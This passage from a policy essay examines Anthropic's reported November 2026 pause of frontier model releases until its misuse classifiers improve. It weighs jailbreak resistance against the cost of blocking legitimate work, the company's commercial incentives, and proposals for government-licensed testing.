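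### The November 2026 pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop). The pause had already delayed some launches.

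Some news coverage merged the release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it. The release pause applies to models that Anthropic had already developed far enough to plan a launch, and it is directly relevant to jailbreaks.

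The pause follows the rule in Clymer and colleagues' example, where a developer doesn't release a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities. But in explaining it, Amodei gives no figure for the required standard or for how far the classifiers fell short. Anthropic could make the decision easier to check by stating how long the new classifiers must withstand expert attack and how much harmless work they may block, then letting its embedded evaluators report the results.

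The limit on harmless work matters because stricter filters can also do harm. In the invented example above, a filter that halved the share of people who get past the safeguards would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year. If it also blocked 100,000 legitimate tasks a year worth $100 each, it would cost as much as it saved. It would do more harm than good if some of those tasks were security repairs, because the unrepaired flaws would help attackers, or if blocked attackers moved to another model. Vetted access could reduce the cost to $2 million if approved users could still do 80% of the blocked tasks.

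Many people would give up much more than this calculation suggests to avoid even a small chance of an irreversible disaster such as a pandemic. But strict filters also hinder researchers, who use the same knowledge to develop vaccines and treatments. The EU code encourages developers to find methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and recognises that this precision takes more technical effort.

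A developer making this decision has a financial interest in the outcome. Weak filters can bring in customers and revenue, while other people bear most of the damage from an attack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

The pause is some evidence that a company will hold back a product despite that interest. But a reputation for caution can also be valuable, so the pause is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it may seem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. She also reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security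 work, which is a more tangible sacrifice.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He would require a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while methods for assessing risk are so poor. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.
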